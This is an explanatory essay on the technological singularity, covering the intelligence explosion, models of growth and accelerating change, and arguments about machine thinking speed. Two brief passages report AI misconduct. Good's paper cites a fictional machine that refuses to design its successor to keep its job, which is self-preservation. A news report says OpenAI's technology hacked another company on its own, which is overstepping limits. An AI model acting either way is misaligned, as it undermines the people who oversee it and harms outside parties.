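# Could human-level AI push technology ahead faster than people can follow? The singularity argument and the case for doubt

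## What a technological singularity would be

A technological singularity is a supposed point beyond which technology changes too fast for people to follow, steer or predict. Most versions of the idea start from human-level AI, which is AI that can do the intellectual work of a capable person across most fields. That work includes designing AI systems, so human-level AI might help build a better system, which might help build a better one still. This process is called recursive self-improvement. If it sharply accelerated AI progress, the result would be an intelligence explosion. The transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it is called takeoff, and it could be fast or slow.

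For decades the idea of a singularity was discussed mostly in science fiction and by a few mathematicians and computer scientists. By late 2026 it is in the business news. Current AI systems converse, write software and work through long computer tasks with little supervision. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) describes AI as beginning to operate at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously, and *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's technology hacked another company on its own that July. Some heads of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founder Clark and OpenAI's Sam Altman, have said that the singularity has begun, although by December Altman was saying only that humanity was "on the eve" of it. The term has no agreed measurable threshold, as *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) points out, so it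 is hard to say what would make such a statement true or false. This is partly because the word has meant different things since it first came into use.

### Where the idea came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops having an ordinary value, often because it runs off to infinity. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to human history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), an obituary of his friend, a fellow mathematician who had also worked on the theory of computing. In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He did not date the conversation, explain how the singularity would come about, or connect it with intelligent machines.

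The British mathematician Irving John Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper that grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

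Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", but his argument doesn't establish that. It gives a reason to expect that such a machine could improve on human designs, but doesn't show how much better each design would be than the one before, how long each round would take, or whether improvements would get harder to find. It also starts with a machine already far beyond any person, and Good only guessed at the step up to that level. He was responding to B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, a figure for which he offered no evidence.

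Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. He also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the year 2000, but none was. The paper responds to an objection from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

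Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematical sciences at San Diego State University, connected the word to the mechanism. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In a short article in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he compared the creation of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole, which is impenetrable to an observer. He was complaining partly as a novelist, because a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

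Ten years later Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, set the idea out at length for a symposium with NASA backing. People would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years (Vinge would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030), and shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". The essay lists four routes:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
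- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single intelligence
- links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

Vinge supported the forecast of acceleration with an analogy from evolution. Animals adapt to problems and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads first. A mind that ran such trials much faster again would open a similar gap between itself and people. Vinge called a human-like mind running at very high speed "weak superhumanity", which later writers call speed superintelligence. He used "strong superhumanity" for a difference in quality. He thought quality mattered more than speed, because a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years of dog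 life would probably not arrive at any human insight.

Vinge also argued that if the singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, and a country that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. But he was not certain that it was possible. If human brains turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed, or if people could not automate the design of ever more complicated hardware, he expected progress in computers to level off in the early 2000s, leaving some very powerful machines that would never become conscious.

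As Vinge read the obituary, von Neumann was thinking of ordinary technological progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it people would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described events after the singularity as being "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

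### Three meanings of the word

By 2007, the term "singularity" covered several ideas. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, sorted them into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in that field. He described a modest core claim and a strong claim for each school.

One school uses "singularity" to mean accelerating change. On this view, people use technology to build better technology, so change is faster today than it was five hundred years ago, and anyone who judges the future by the change in their own lifetime will underestimate it. In the strong form, progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who wrote of a "law of accelerating returns", is the best-known advocate.

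Vinge's school uses "singularity" to mean an event horizon, a limit past which nobody can see. It argues that human brains have produced all technological and social progress so far, and that a future shaped by smarter minds will differ in kind. The strong form of the claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. This goes too far, since people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A spectator who cannot guess the next move can still guess who will win.

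The remaining school, that of Good and Yudkowsky, uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion. Technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Yudkowsky compared the strong form to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, the process grows until it reaches physical limits, and if fewer than one, it dies down.

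Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the event horizon, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, in which progress would outpace the old trend. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found nine meanings in the literature and reduced them to much the same three groups. In one of the nine, the singularity is the moment when progress is fastest, just before it begins to slow, which is almost the reverse of runaway progress.

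### Four kinds of growth

Which of these meanings is plausible depends a good deal on the shape of the growth. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds a constant percentage, so each doubling takes equally long, as with savings at a fixed rate of interest. When the percentage rate keeps rising, the growth is super-exponential. The most extreme form is singular growth, in which the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. S-shaped, or logistic, growth looks exponential early on and then flattens towards a ceiling as something it depends on runs short.

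One equation produces all of these except the S-shape:

dX/dt = g·X^φ

Here X is the level of technology, dX/dt is the speed at which it rises, g is a constant, and the exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly the existing level contributes to further growth. If φ is 0, the existing level has no effect and growth is linear. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, the formula gives an infinite X at a finite date.

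All four curves in the table start at 1 and reach 2 after five years. The singular curve uses φ = 2, and the S-shaped curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | S-shaped | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 100 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 16 | 7.4 | no sensible value |
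| 40 | 9.0 | 256 | 9.9 | no sensible value |

During the first five years, the curves stay within about 13 percent of one another, so it would be hard to tell from rough measurements which one was being followed. The exponential and S-shaped curves stay close for longer. The singular curve pulls away because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. After year ten, the formula gives negative numbers and no longer describes anything real.

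Sandberg said that few if any writers believe progress in some field will literally become infinite, and complained that the word "singularity" leads critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Some economists do reject equations with φ above 1 as unphysical. Sandberg answered that such an equation can describe growth accurately for a while, until something it leaves out limits growth.

Human population grew roughly this way. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a singular curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity in late 2026. Their reasoning resembled Good's loop. Hart (2026) explains in *News just in* that people, unlike bacteria in a dish, can think, so a larger population may also be better at finding ways to support itself. The paper's title gave Friday 13 November 2026 as doomsday. According to Gibbs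 (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the exact day was a joke about von Foerster's birthday, and the margin of error was five and a half years either way.

The date has now passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. Yet Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that population followed a singular curve closely from about 1700 to 2000 and only then dropped below it. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the model had left out the possibility that people would choose to have fewer children. That change could not be foreseen from the curve's close fit over the previous three centuries.

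### Three claims that can come apart

People who say "the singularity is coming" usually mean that AI will speed up AI research, that it will speed up technology in general, and that people will be unable to keep up. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

The claim about AI research is Good's loop, in which AI helps build better AI. It concerns a single industry and can be true without an intelligence explosion. If AI tools made researchers twice as fast and the gain stopped there, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. For an intelligence explosion, each round of improvement has to speed up the next by more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down.

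Progress in medicines, batteries, aircraft and power stations depends on physical experiments, factories and permits as well as on ideas. AI systems might therefore improve very quickly while most other technology advanced at about its old speed. Or AI research could stall while other technology kept advancing, because chemists and engineers could still spend decades getting more out of the AI systems they already had.

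Whether people can keep pace depends on people and their institutions as much as on machines. Von Neumann and Ulam could worry about this without having AI in mind, and a society whose laws and schools adapt slowly may fall behind even moderate change. People may still cope with very fast change if AI systems help them understand it or governments slow it down. Sanders reports that Altman has asked for limits on how far AI may outrun people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Following change, steering it and predicting it are also separate abilities. For example, most patients could not follow the chemistry of the drugs they take, but regulators still decide which drugs go on sale.

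A singularity in Vinge's full sense requires all three claims to be true, and each needs its own evidence. If a programmer at an AI company can now do a week's work in a day, that is evidence about AI research, but very little evidence about how long a drug trial will take or whether a parliament can keep up.

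## Whether technological change has been speeding up

The oldest argument for a singularity is historical and mostly concerns technology in general. The time between major advances seems to have been shrinking since long before computers, so very rapid change in this century would continue an old pattern. But exponential growth has a constant percentage rate and never becomes infinite in a finite time, so the bolder versions of the argument depend on the rate itself having risen.

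### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats biological evolution and technology as one process in which each stage makes the tools for the next. Evolution produced DNA, which stored the results of earlier trials, and much later a species with hands and the ability to reason. That species could make tools far faster than genes could change, and better tools sped up the making of further tools. Kurzweil added a second feedback in which people spend more on improving a technology as it gets cheaper and more useful, which also raises the growth rate. In Kurzweil's account, any one method eventually reaches its limits, but another takes over.

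The best evidence for the law is in computing. Kurzweil plotted the computing speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001, so growth was faster than exponential. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last part of this trend. Before chips came mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and the trend held through each change. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a sixth technology to follow.

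Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress in technology as a whole was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Steady doubling actually gives about 15,000 years; getting 20,000 requires counting each whole decade at the speed reached by its end. The larger problem is that nobody has a way to measure a "year of progress" across medicine, farming, transport and computing together, as they can measure computing speed per dollar.

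Kurzweil instead looked at milestones. A chart called "Countdown to Singularity", in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking steadily towards the present. Kurzweil expected readers to suspect that he had picked events to fit, so he also plotted fifteen different lists, including Carl Sagan's and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s. The lists differ on events and dates but follow much the same line.

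### Problems with the milestone chart

The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the present and extended the line. He wrote in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) that the singularity should then have been imminent, not forty years away. Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a plot with two logarithmic axes. A forecaster can extend a trend only along an ordinary time axis, and only after checking that it will not reach a limit. This is a fair answer to Drum, but it also means the chart can't support any date for the singularity.

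Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, took the objection further in The Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, first posted in 2006. He argued that a chart of this kind always puts the singularity at the moment the chart is drawn. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn one in 1800, it would have pointed to 1800. Kelly reposted the essay twenty years later because he still thinks the singularity will always seem imminent. He also told Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, that people can recognise a real singularity only in retrospect. He said language was one that nobody living through it would have noticed.

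The reason is that the time axis counts years before the present on a logarithmic scale, which never reaches zero. Suppose someone picks one event for each power of ten, from a billion years ago to a hundred million, ten million and so on down to ten years ago. The gaps between events are 900 million years, 90 million, 9 million and so on, and the points form a perfectly straight line whatever the events are. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) argued that list makers unintentionally do something close to this because they tie their timelines to their own day.

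Kelly's essay mistakenly describes the straight line as exponential growth. On these axes, a straight line of this slope means singular growth, which becomes infinite at whatever date the chart's maker chose as zero. That makes the choice of zero even more important. A fair test would compare lists of events drawn up in different centuries. If each list showed events becoming more frequent towards the date it was written, the pattern would come from the list makers.

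Kurzweil's fifteen lists can't provide this test. They are good evidence that he didn't pick the events to suit his argument, but their compilers all lived in roughly the same period and knew recent history in more detail than ancient history. The lists could agree because change has sped up, or because the compilers share a bias toward recent events.

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil answered Kelly that "singularity" was a metaphor for an event horizon, not for a point of infinity. Ordinary exponential growth could bring about a singularity in this sense, but the chart can't then supply its date. Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, depend heavily on comparisons between computers and brains.

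Even if the past acceleration is real, it may not continue. Modis, a physicist whose work supplied two of Kurzweil's fifteen lists, argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that apparent exponentials in nature always turn out to be the early part of an S-curve. For example, cumulative US oil production fitted an exponential well from 1859 to 1951 and then fell below it. Kurzweil accepts that each method follows an S-curve but expects new methods to keep replacing old ones. Modis replied that the whole succession follows a larger S-curve, which also flattens. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis used his own set of milestones, which Kurzweil also plotted, to estimate that change had peaked around 1990.

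Modis also tried to estimate how much growth remains. An S-curve differs from an exponential by 15 percent once it reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, so a process that has only just begun to depart from an exponential can still grow about sevenfold. A process that has not yet departed from one could have much further to go. Modis had a weak basis for ruling that out. He relied on a rule of thumb that nothing below about a tenth of its final size can seriously affect society, and he supported it partly with the example of tree seedlings, which rabbits can eat.

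Modis's forecasts have not done well either. He predicted that the number of transistors per processor would rise at most eightfold further. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion, about 26 times as many as the Intel processor he expected in 2012, though it is a larger chip of a different kind. He also found that an S-curve fitted American economic output three times better than an exponential, and predicted that growth would slow progressively from 2013. The economy grew by nearly 3 percent in both 2023 and 2024, faster than in 2012 or 2013. All physical growth must level off eventually, but Modis expected both slowdowns too soon.

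### Population and output since prehistory

Population figures are a better test than milestones because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of which inventions mattered. In a 1993 paper, *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer used population estimates going back a million years to test a theory. Each person has some chance of inventing something, and once an idea exists everyone can use it, so twice as many people produce ideas twice as fast. For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer people, and the extra people had more ideas. On this theory, the population's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size, which is the singular growth equation with φ equal to 2.

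Kremer found that the theory fitted the record well until recent times. He also tested it against a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated five regions: Eurasia with Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. When Europeans began to reconnect them around 1500, the larger landmasses had more advanced technology and denser populations, while the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years before. The theory predicts this pattern, but five cases are few, and the regions differed in other ways, such as which animals and plants people could domesticate.

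If Kremer is right, the acceleration was real, but it happened because the population grew, and individuals became no more inventive. The *Special Present fallacy* post makes a similar point about the last two thousand years of Kurzweil's milestones, which fit a constant rate of two breakthroughs per century per billion people. The loop also depended on prosperity leading people to have more children, which stopped happening in the twentieth century.

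The economist Robin Hanson looked at total world output instead. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes two million years of growth as a few long periods, or modes, each with a steady doubling time. A new way of making a living starts small inside the old economy, grows faster, and eventually dominates it. Hanson fitted two models to the record. Both gave a doubling time of about 230,000 years for hunting and about 900 for farming. The first model simply added the modes together and gave 15 years for industry, close to the actual pace at the time. Hanson preferred the second, in which old and new modes can support or compete with each other. In that model, the industrial mode is faster still but takes over very gradually.

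| Mode | Doubling time | When it came to dominate | Speed relative to the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 times |

Hanson then asked what would happen if there were another jump of the same size. Dividing 6.3 years by the speed-ups in the table gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At that pace, within six years of the change becoming noticeable, the economy would grow by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. The simple sum gives a wider range, from about three weeks to four years, because it splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps. In an earlier mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson gave a range of one month to four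 years and said the change might come within fifty years. He thought computers might bring about the next mode by replacing most human labour.

This extrapolation is more careful than the milestone chart, but it still depends on three jumps, one of them from animal brains to human economies. The data before 10,000 BC come from only two population estimates. Hanson found the timing less reliable than the speed. When he used only data up to 1900, his preferred version gave almost the same industrial doubling time but had industry taking over in 2060 instead of 2020.

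Under that version's formula, growth in the year industry takes over should be the average of the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5 percent a year. In the decade before the 2020 pandemic, world output grew by 3 to 4 percent a year, slower than in the late 1990s, when it was growing fast enough to double in 15 years. This doesn't rule out a new growth mode, but growth was slowing when it should have been speeding up under Hanson's formula.

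### Slower growth since 1970

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argued that the fastest progress is behind us, at least in the United States. Output per hour of work grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and about 1.6 percent from 1970 to 2014. Total factor productivity, the usual rough measure of technology, compares output with the labour and capital used to produce it. It grew only about a third as fast in the later period. Gordon attributes the slowdown to the fact that electricity, the combustion engine, running water and modern medicine transformed almost every part of life, and each could do so only once. Computers raised productivity growth from about 1994 to 2004, but the effect then faded.

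A common reply is that output statistics miss the value of free digital services. Gordon answers that the statistics also missed much of the value of earlier inventions, such as electric light and antibiotics, so correcting these errors might not remove the slowdown.

The physicist Jonathan Huebner dated the peak much earlier. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he divided the number of major innovations each year by world population and found that the rate peaked in 1873. American patents per head peaked around 1915. But world population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so innovations per head could fall a long way while the yearly number kept rising. Huebner took his list of innovations from a published history of science and technology, so his result depends on the list maker's judgement as much as Kurzweil's opposite result does. Patent counts depend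 on patent law and company habits as well as on inventions.

The most useful evidence on this side comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared rates of progress with the number of researchers producing them. In their best-known case, Moore's law, the density of transistors on chips kept doubling about every two years, but this took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Progress per researcher fell by about 7 percent a year, which halves it roughly every decade. They found similar declines in farming and medicine. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but growth had not increased.

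Kurzweil saw the smooth exponential of Moore's law as an evolutionary process whose own results drove it forward, helped by growing investment. On these figures, the growing investment was essential, because progress would have slowed sharply if chip companies had kept the number of researchers at its 1971 level.

Productivity growth may not be exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compared two models of total factor productivity across countries and periods, one in which it rises by a constant percentage each year and one in which it rises by a constant amount. The constant-amount model fitted better, even when the analysis started from the assumption that it was unlikely to be right. In that model, growth is linear and its percentage rate falls over time. But *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830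 and 1930, so productivity growth has sped up over the centuries, in rare jumps with steady periods between them. This pattern is closer to Hanson's picture than to Kurzweil's smooth curve. It is consistent with a slower period since 1970 and doesn't rule out another jump.

### Fast progress in one sector

Recent growth has also been very uneven. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), the economist John Quiggin republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book because he thought it already contained the analysis that the current debate about AI and growth needed. In the review, he argued that progress outside computing and communications had become very slow. His copy of the book took six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as it would have taken his great-grandfather to get one by steamship, while anyone with an internet connection could download many books in minutes. Americans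 spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, often travelling more slowly.

Whether the fast sector pulls the rest along depends on how people respond to cheaper computing. In *Singularity review repost* (2012), Quiggin explained this using the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people buy when the price falls. If the price of computing halves and people buy three times as much, they spend more on it in total, and its share of the economy grows. If they buy only 50% more, they spend less, and computing's share shrinks as it becomes nearly free, while everything else continues at its old pace. Steady growth continues only if halving the price roughly doubles the quantity people buy, a condition Quiggin called a knife-edge.

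Communications are an example of the faster outcome. Quiggin estimated that productivity grew by 4 or 5 percent a year for decades, then progress jumped to 70 percent a year around 1990 in the types of communication that people could digitise. A few years of growth at that rate across the whole economy would be close to a singularity in practice. But he also saw a reason why demand might stay near the knife-edge. In weather forecasting, for example, each equal improvement takes several times more computation than the last, so exponentially cheaper computing produces only linear progress.

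JW Mason, commenting on the 2012 post, thought the evidence favoured the slower outcome. Between 2001 and 2011, the official quantity of computers in the United States rose 133 percent, but their total value rose only 3 percent. Almost all the growth in quantity came from statisticians' adjustments for better quality, and such adjustments push the measured response towards the dividing line whatever buyers actually do.

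*The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) applies the argument to AI in a new introduction from late November. Quiggin writes that if very capable AI agents arrive, AI could grow fast enough to take over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform coding and mathematics but leave most other work largely unchanged. He finds the second outcome a little more plausible, but adds that "no one can tell for sure". The economist William Nordhaus has proposed tests that use economic data to look for signs of the first outcome.

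### What the past can show about human-level AI

History shows that growth rates can change enormously. Someone in 4000 BC who knew only hunting and early farming would have had no reason to expect output to double within a lifetime, yet it has done so several times since. The familiar growth rate of about 3 percent a year is therefore a poor guide to what is possible. But jumps in the growth rate have been too few, and the early data are too uncertain, to predict when another might come or how large it would be.

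The record also lacks the case that matters most, human-level AI. In every period these studies cover, people did the inventing, and their numbers depended on births and schooling. If human-level AI let companies turn money directly into more researchers by running more copies of a system, Kremer's loop could start again, with more computers rather than more children, and each round could take much less time.

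Bloom and his colleagues found that chip research came to need 18 times as many people to sustain the same rate of progress, and AI researchers would face that difficulty too. But human researchers became more numerous over those decades without thinking noticeably faster, whereas AI researchers might increase in both number and speed.

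## The argument that a machine mind would run faster than neurons

The argument that AI would do research faster than human researchers starts from hardware. Transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons, so a machine that thought the way people do might think millions of times faster.

*Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, a 1994 *Scientific American* article by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argues that engineers could design "mind-children" that think a million times faster than people. Events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than events in brain cells. Half a minute might seem as long to these minds as a year does to us. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster could do a year's worth of thinking in about 32 seconds, and about 900 years' worth in an eight-hour night.

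Vinge called this kind of speed superintelligence "weak superhumanity". It needn't reason better than a good engineer. But people would struggle to follow or steer an engineer who did nine centuries of work overnight, so speed alone might be enough for a singularity.

### Neurons and chips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared brains with computers in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts reproduces the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

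| | Brain | Computer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | up to about 200 times a second | about 2 billion times a second | 10 million |
| Signalling | up to 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second | 2.5 million |

Neurons fire so slowly that a brain can't take many steps in sequence in a short time. Bostrom estimates that anything a person does in under a second can use little more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. That works well for recognising a face but badly for long division, where each digit depends on the remainder from the one before. Many important algorithms also have steps that depend on earlier ones, and a fast processor has a great advantage in running them.

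The speed of signals limits how large a mind can be. If a signal must be able to travel between any two parts and back within ten milliseconds, a brain can be no larger than about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could be as large as a dwarf planet. But a very fast mind would lose most of this advantage. At a millionfold speed-up, a subjective second lasts a millionth of a second, so a signal travelling at the speed of light would take a whole subjective second to cross a 300-metre data centre. The machine could be only about two and a half times as wide as a brain if its internal delays, measured in subjective time, were to match the brain's.

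### Designers that run on the chips they design

Fast hardware might also help produce faster hardware. If chip designers were programs running on the chips they designed, each new chip would speed up the design of the next.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a "speed explosion" and quotes Yudkowsky's short 1996 version of the argument. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that AI systems as capable as human designers take over the work. After two years their speed doubles, so they do the next two years' work in one year, the next in six months, and the next in three months. The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

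Twenty doublings in this series would give a speed-up of about a million, and the twentieth would have to take two minutes. In that time the designers would have to finish designing a chip, have it made and move themselves onto it. Faster thinking shortens only the design work, and making a chip takes months. Yudkowsky later marked the article as obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out endless doubling, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be close to the physical limits, so speed could still rise a long way.

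Faster computers have not set off this loop so far because people still do much of the thinking, and the loop requires the designers to speed up as well as their tools. The blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion* includes a guess that giving Intel's engineers much faster computers might cut the doubling time of Moore's law from eighteen months to seventeen.

Chalmers traces the argument to Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field. But the model that Solomonoff published in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) depends on having more researchers, not faster ones. It has two equations:

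dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including artificial scientists, with the human community counted as 1. x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is yearly spending on artificial scientists. The equation for c means that the community grows each year by the number of artificial scientists that the year's spending buys. The equation for x means that computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that human scientists alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. Once there are as many artificial scientists as human ones, the cost halves every two years. The same money then buys more artificial scientists, who bring the cost down even faster.

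In this model, c reaches infinity at a finite date. This takes less than five years if a year's spending would buy, at starting prices, the equivalent of the whole human community. It takes about eleven years at a tenth of that spending and about twenty-one at a hundredth, so the date depends little on money. Solomonoff thought the infinity meant that the equations would break down before then, but he still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold within the eleven years.

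The argument's doubtful assumption is that progress speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers. Moore's law continued at the same pace even as the number of chip researchers rose 18-fold.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared how computer speed would grow if people, computers or both added to the world's knowledge. In his model, each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the work, at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec thought a mixture was most realistic, with people working steadily while computers gradually overtake them. The resulting curve looks like Moore's law for a long time and then turns sharply upwards.

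Moravec admitted that this was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to its effect. He tried weaker and weaker links between knowledge and speed, and most still produced an infinity. When speed rose only in direct proportion to knowledge, the infinity disappeared and growth was exponential.

A later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), returns to the equation dX/dt = g·X^φ and shows how φ affects when X becomes infinite. If X starts out growing fast enough to double in two years, then by Moravec's formula it reaches infinity after about 3 years when φ is 2, 29 years when φ is 1.1, and nearly 290 years when φ is 1.01. A model can therefore contain a singularity that is centuries away. Moravec also found equations whose solutions grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite.

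Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Solomonoff and Moravec modelled this feedback loop long before economists' recent papers. Like Sandberg, Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity.

### From fast parts to fast thought

All these models assume that computers can do a researcher's thinking, and the millionfold figure also assumes that a mind would run as fast as its parts. A human brain has nearly 100 billion neurons working at the same time. If a processor switches ten million times faster than a neuron but has to do the work of ten million neurons one after another, it runs no faster than the brain. Even if each neuron's work took only one tick of the processor's clock, keeping up with a whole brain would take about ten thousand such processors. Each neuron also receives signals through about a thousand connections, so the real number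 would be much higher, and running faster than the brain would take still more hardware.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow for some of this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that transistors must switch a thousand times in a row to do the work of one neural spike. Even then, by their estimate, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person, and a subjective year would take about 53 minutes. The estimate leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire, for which there is no agreed figure. It also assumes enough circuits to handle all the neurons at once. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it to illustrate what physics allows, and don't predict that anyone will build such a machine.

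A single line of reasoning in today's AI systems runs far more slowly than the chips they run on. A language model writes one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time, and it needs all the earlier tokens before it can produce the next.

The blog post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, written when the H100 was Nvidia's latest AI chip, estimates how fast a language model can run. The model's main operation is multiplying large tables of numbers. An older Nvidia chip, the A100, ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but when it runs efficiently, each multiplication takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model had about a hundred layers, each with at least two multiplications that had to happen in order. Two hundred multiplications take 20 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 50 tokens a second, or one token for every 28 million ticks.

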